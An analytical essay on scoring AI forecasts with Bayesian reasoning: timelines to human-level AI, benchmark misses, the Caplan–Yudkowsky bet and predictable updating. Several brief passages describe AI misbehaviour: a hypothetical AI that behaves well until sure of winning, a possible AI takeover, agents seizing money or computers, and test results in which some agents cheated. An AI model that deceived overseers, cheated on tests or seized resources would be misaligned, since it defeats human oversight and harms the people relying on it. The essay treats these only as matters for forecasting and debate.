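If human-level AI did not arrive in 2027, that would be only weak evidence against the forecasters, even at the highest probability in their range. Its arrival that year would be much stronger evidence for them, favouring their forecast over the rival one by between 7 to 1 and 13 to 1.

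If the milestone has not been reached by the end of 2027, that would also be weak evidence that it is far away. Someone who gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and an 85% chance of arriving before 2031 should then give it a 70% chance of arriving in the next three years. Critics who announced in January 2028 that the idea had failed would be making the same mistake as the students who ignored that finding a drawer empty raises the probability for each remaining drawer.

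The forecast about replacing human researchers is a better test, because the authors all thought it likely in 2027. If "likely" means 75%, a miss would favour a rival who said 15% by 3.4 to 1. If that forecast fails, the failure of the forecast about AI better than top experts at virtually everything would add no further evidence, because AI that cannot replace the best AI researchers does not meet that standard.

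The forecast that AI will replace researchers in 2027 also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", a condition that may matter soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, carries reports from the end of November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI had called for a slower pace without giving details. If companies stop for a year and AI does not replace researchers in 2027, we will learn as little about the forecast as we learned about the 50% estimate of nuclear use when Russia withdrew from Kherson. If they pause for two weeks, the forecast should still apply. The forecast would be much easier to judge if the forecasters said now how long a delay would count as substantial.

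### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own and other people's AI forecasts against 18 months of results and found that they had mostly underestimated progress. People who remember Simon tend to assume that such forecasts are too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
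| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: median of about 2054 | AI solution published in September 2026 |

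Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

An early event counts against a slow forecast by the same rule that counts a quiet period against a fast one. The median of 2054 came from a survey of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024. With a constant hazard, a 50% chance by 2054 implies only about a 4% chance by September 2026. If the event happened by then, a rival who had given it 50% by that month would gain on the survey forecast by about 12 to 1. That is more than the 90% forecaster in the opening example lost over a quiet decade. Todd had given only 7% by the end of 2027.

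The misses are less independent than they look. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, so several of them were too slow at once when the faster trend continued. He also names a simpler mistake, which is to add the same number of percentage points each year. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecast made this way will fall behind.

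Not all forecasts were too slow. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, looks too high. Forecasts about AI therefore do not consistently run early or late. Simon's failed forecast was a poor guide to the size or direction of errors sixty years later, and the errors of 2025 may be an equally poor guide to those of 2027.

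### Arrival and catastrophe

All of these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by some date combines two chances. Let A be the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then, and q the chance that it causes a catastrophe by then if it does arrive. The survival probability is

S = 1 − A × q

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of AI catastrophe may think human-level AI is 50% likely to arrive and 20% likely to be disastrous if it does, or that it is 10% likely to arrive and certain to be disastrous. The overall probability is the same, but how much a year without catastrophe counts against each forecast depends on whether human-level AI has arrived.

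Suppose an observer thinks A is equally likely to be 90% or 10% and, separately, q is equally likely to be 50% or 1%. The table shows what the observer should believe after each of three possible reports at the deadline.

| What the observer learns | Credence that A was 90% | Credence that q is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Powerful AI did not arrive | 10% | 50% |
| It arrived, and no catastrophe followed | 90% | 34% |
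| Only that there was no catastrophe | 44% | 43% |

The years before the AI arrives test the arrival forecast but don't change q, which only the years after arrival can test directly. The seven decades since 1956 are therefore no direct evidence of how dangerous an AI better than every expert would be, just as Bakun and Lindh's missed date was no evidence of how much damage a Parkfield earthquake would do. Safe experience with weaker systems provides a little evidence, but the anti-caution argument applies here too, since the patient's first safe doses were poor evidence about a much larger one.

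The claim that AI will one day kill everyone has no deadline, so a year without catastrophe does not contradict it. If it came true, nobody would survive to confirm it. A believer can also say that any AI that has done no harm is not yet powerful enough. Some versions of the theory add that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was sure of winning, so good behaviour is as likely if they are true as if they are false.

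None of this makes the claim false or even unlikely, but believers need to name interim signs that could count either for or against it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls hearing a worried researcher say in 2018 that he would accept experimental evidence as grounds for concern, but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. That violates conservation of expected evidence. If finding deception in AI systems would raise someone's estimate of q, careful searches that find none must lower it, though perhaps by very little if the theory implies that the AI would hide its deception. In early December 2026, AI Forecast Ledger relayed test results in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than their rivals' agents. A pessimist who would have cited the opposite result should find this one slightly reassuring.

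Some pessimists give dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within six to 12 months. How much a year without a takeover would count against this forecast depends on the probability behind "potential". It would favor a rival forecast of no takeover by 1.1 to 1 if that probability were 10%, and by 2 to 1 if it were 50%. Observers should also record whether the very rapid progress that Christiano expects has happened, because without it the year would have tested only his forecast of when that progress would arrive.

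### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

People who expect the world to end have little reason to bet on it, because their winnings would be worthless afterwards. In early 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known AI pessimists, solved this problem by having Caplan pay in advance. They bet on whether AI outside human control would end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

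Yudkowsky, the pessimist, is paid first and can spend the money before the catastrophe he predicts. For Caplan, who thought the danger negligible, the bet is a loan repaid double after 13 years, a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. Yudkowsky's probability of catastrophe can't be inferred from the bet alone, because his willingness to take it also depends on how much he prefers money now to money later.

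| How much less a dollar is worth to him for each year he waits | Chance of doom at which the bet breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |

A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% above inflation would do better to take the loan than the bet, because a bank loan also goes unpaid if the world ends. The bet is therefore better as a public commitment than as a way to make money.

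Bets in which the optimist pays first, and is repaid if no catastrophe occurs, work poorly for moderate pessimists with long horizons. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe by the deadline at 10%, and values later money as much as money now, should promise to repay at most $111 for each $100. That is a return of 0.8% a year over 13 years, which few optimists would accept, but 11% over one year, which many would. A person who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within the next year can therefore find someone to bet with far more easily than a person who gives the same chance by 2040.

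If Caplan wins his bet with Yudkowsky, the result will favor a 1% forecast of AI doom over a 50% forecast by about 2 to 1, and over a 10% forecast by only 1.1 to 1. If powerful AI has not arrived by 2030, Caplan will win without the bet having tested whether such AI is deadly. His win will count for considerably more if powerful AI arrives in 2027 and people are still living normally three years later. Most pessimists never considered the nearly ten years that have already passed to be the dangerous ones, so survival so far is very weak evidence against Yudkowsky's theory.

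Under these terms, the optimist would also win if an AI disaster killed half of humanity, and Yudkowsky would owe $200. Two people who want to learn more from a bet could choose an earlier sign on which their theories disagree, such as whether AI agents will have seized money or computers on a large scale by a given date. Both would probably be alive to settle it. The hard part is finding a measure that both sides accept, as it was with the 15 trends that Simon's critics proposed in 1995.

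### Predictable updating

Many people became more worried about AI each time a better model appeared. Carlsmith argued in 2023 that people who expect this to happen to them should become more worried now. In a 2021 report he had given a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by 2070 and a 5% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then, which implied only an 8% chance of catastrophe once such AI existed. When he imagined facing machines that were far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

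His point is that conservation of expected evidence requires only that the probability-weighted average of your possible future estimates equal your current one. The direction of change is therefore often predictable, despite the common slogan that a rational person can never predict how their beliefs will change. Suppose you give an 80% chance that the next model will be frighteningly capable, with a 50% chance of doom if it is and 10% if it is not. Your overall estimate is 42%. You should be 80% confident that it will soon rise to 50%, which is exactly balanced by the 20% chance that it will fall to 10%.

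Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace in which not seeing a sign raises the risk. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. When you pass that point and see no sign, the risk rises to 10%. Someone who thinks human-level AI is likely to arrive but unlikely to be fatal is in a similar position. As their probability of arrival, A, rises towards 1, their probability of catastrophe rises towards q. If someone's estimate of the chance of arrival by 2028 rose from 10% in August 2026 to 50% in November, and they held q at 20%, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 2% to 10%, even though they thought AI was no more dangerous than before.

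There are limits on how large such a rise someone can reasonably expect. People should assign at most a 50% chance to their credence ever doubling, and at most a 10% chance to it ever growing tenfold. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% should therefore be at least 90% sure of never reaching 1%. If that sceptic also thinks AI is fairly likely to do most scientific research soon, and admits that this would push their estimate past 1%, their current 0.1% is too low. The same limit applies to someone who is 99.9% sure of doom and can imagine evidence that would give them some hope.

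Carlsmith also sensibly warns against applying this too strictly. People often made their past estimates carelessly, and someone who discovers that an old estimate was far too low should correct it at once, even if that estimate implied that such a large correction was nearly impossible.

### Whether the forecasts are really plans

In November 2026 the computer scientist Ben Recht attacked the whole practice of forecasting AI doom in *The Doom Franchise* (Recht 2026). He calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts". He argues that they are based on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, and so describe what the companies intend to build. When companies with trillions of dollars then build it, he says, nobody should be impressed that the scenario came true. He compares the genre to Ehrlich's famine predictions and the computer models that followed them,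 and objects that charts and simulations turn a political choice into a technical question that only experts may discuss.

The criticism fits some of the evidence. Todd found that company leaders forecast better than most other groups, as one would expect, since they can see the plans and budgets. Kokotajlo and colleagues list experience at OpenAI among their sources, though they also list trend extrapolations and war games. If a scenario describes a plan, there is good reason not to treat its dates as fixed, because people can change the plan.

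But observers can still score a forecast that rests on a plan like any other, because it assigns a probability to 2027 passing uneventfully. Such plans can also fail. By one account that Muehlhauser quotes, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, which it failed to do.

Recht's argument is stronger against forecasts of catastrophe. A company's plan can explain why powerful AI arrives on time, but no plan specifies that the company will lose control of it. Recht suggests that technologists want a machine god to rule the Earth, even if it kills everyone, but this goes well beyond the evidence that they want to build very capable machines. Forecasters who were right about revenue, benchmarks and automated research have earned much more trust about the arrival of powerful AI than about q, which depends on whether people can control it.
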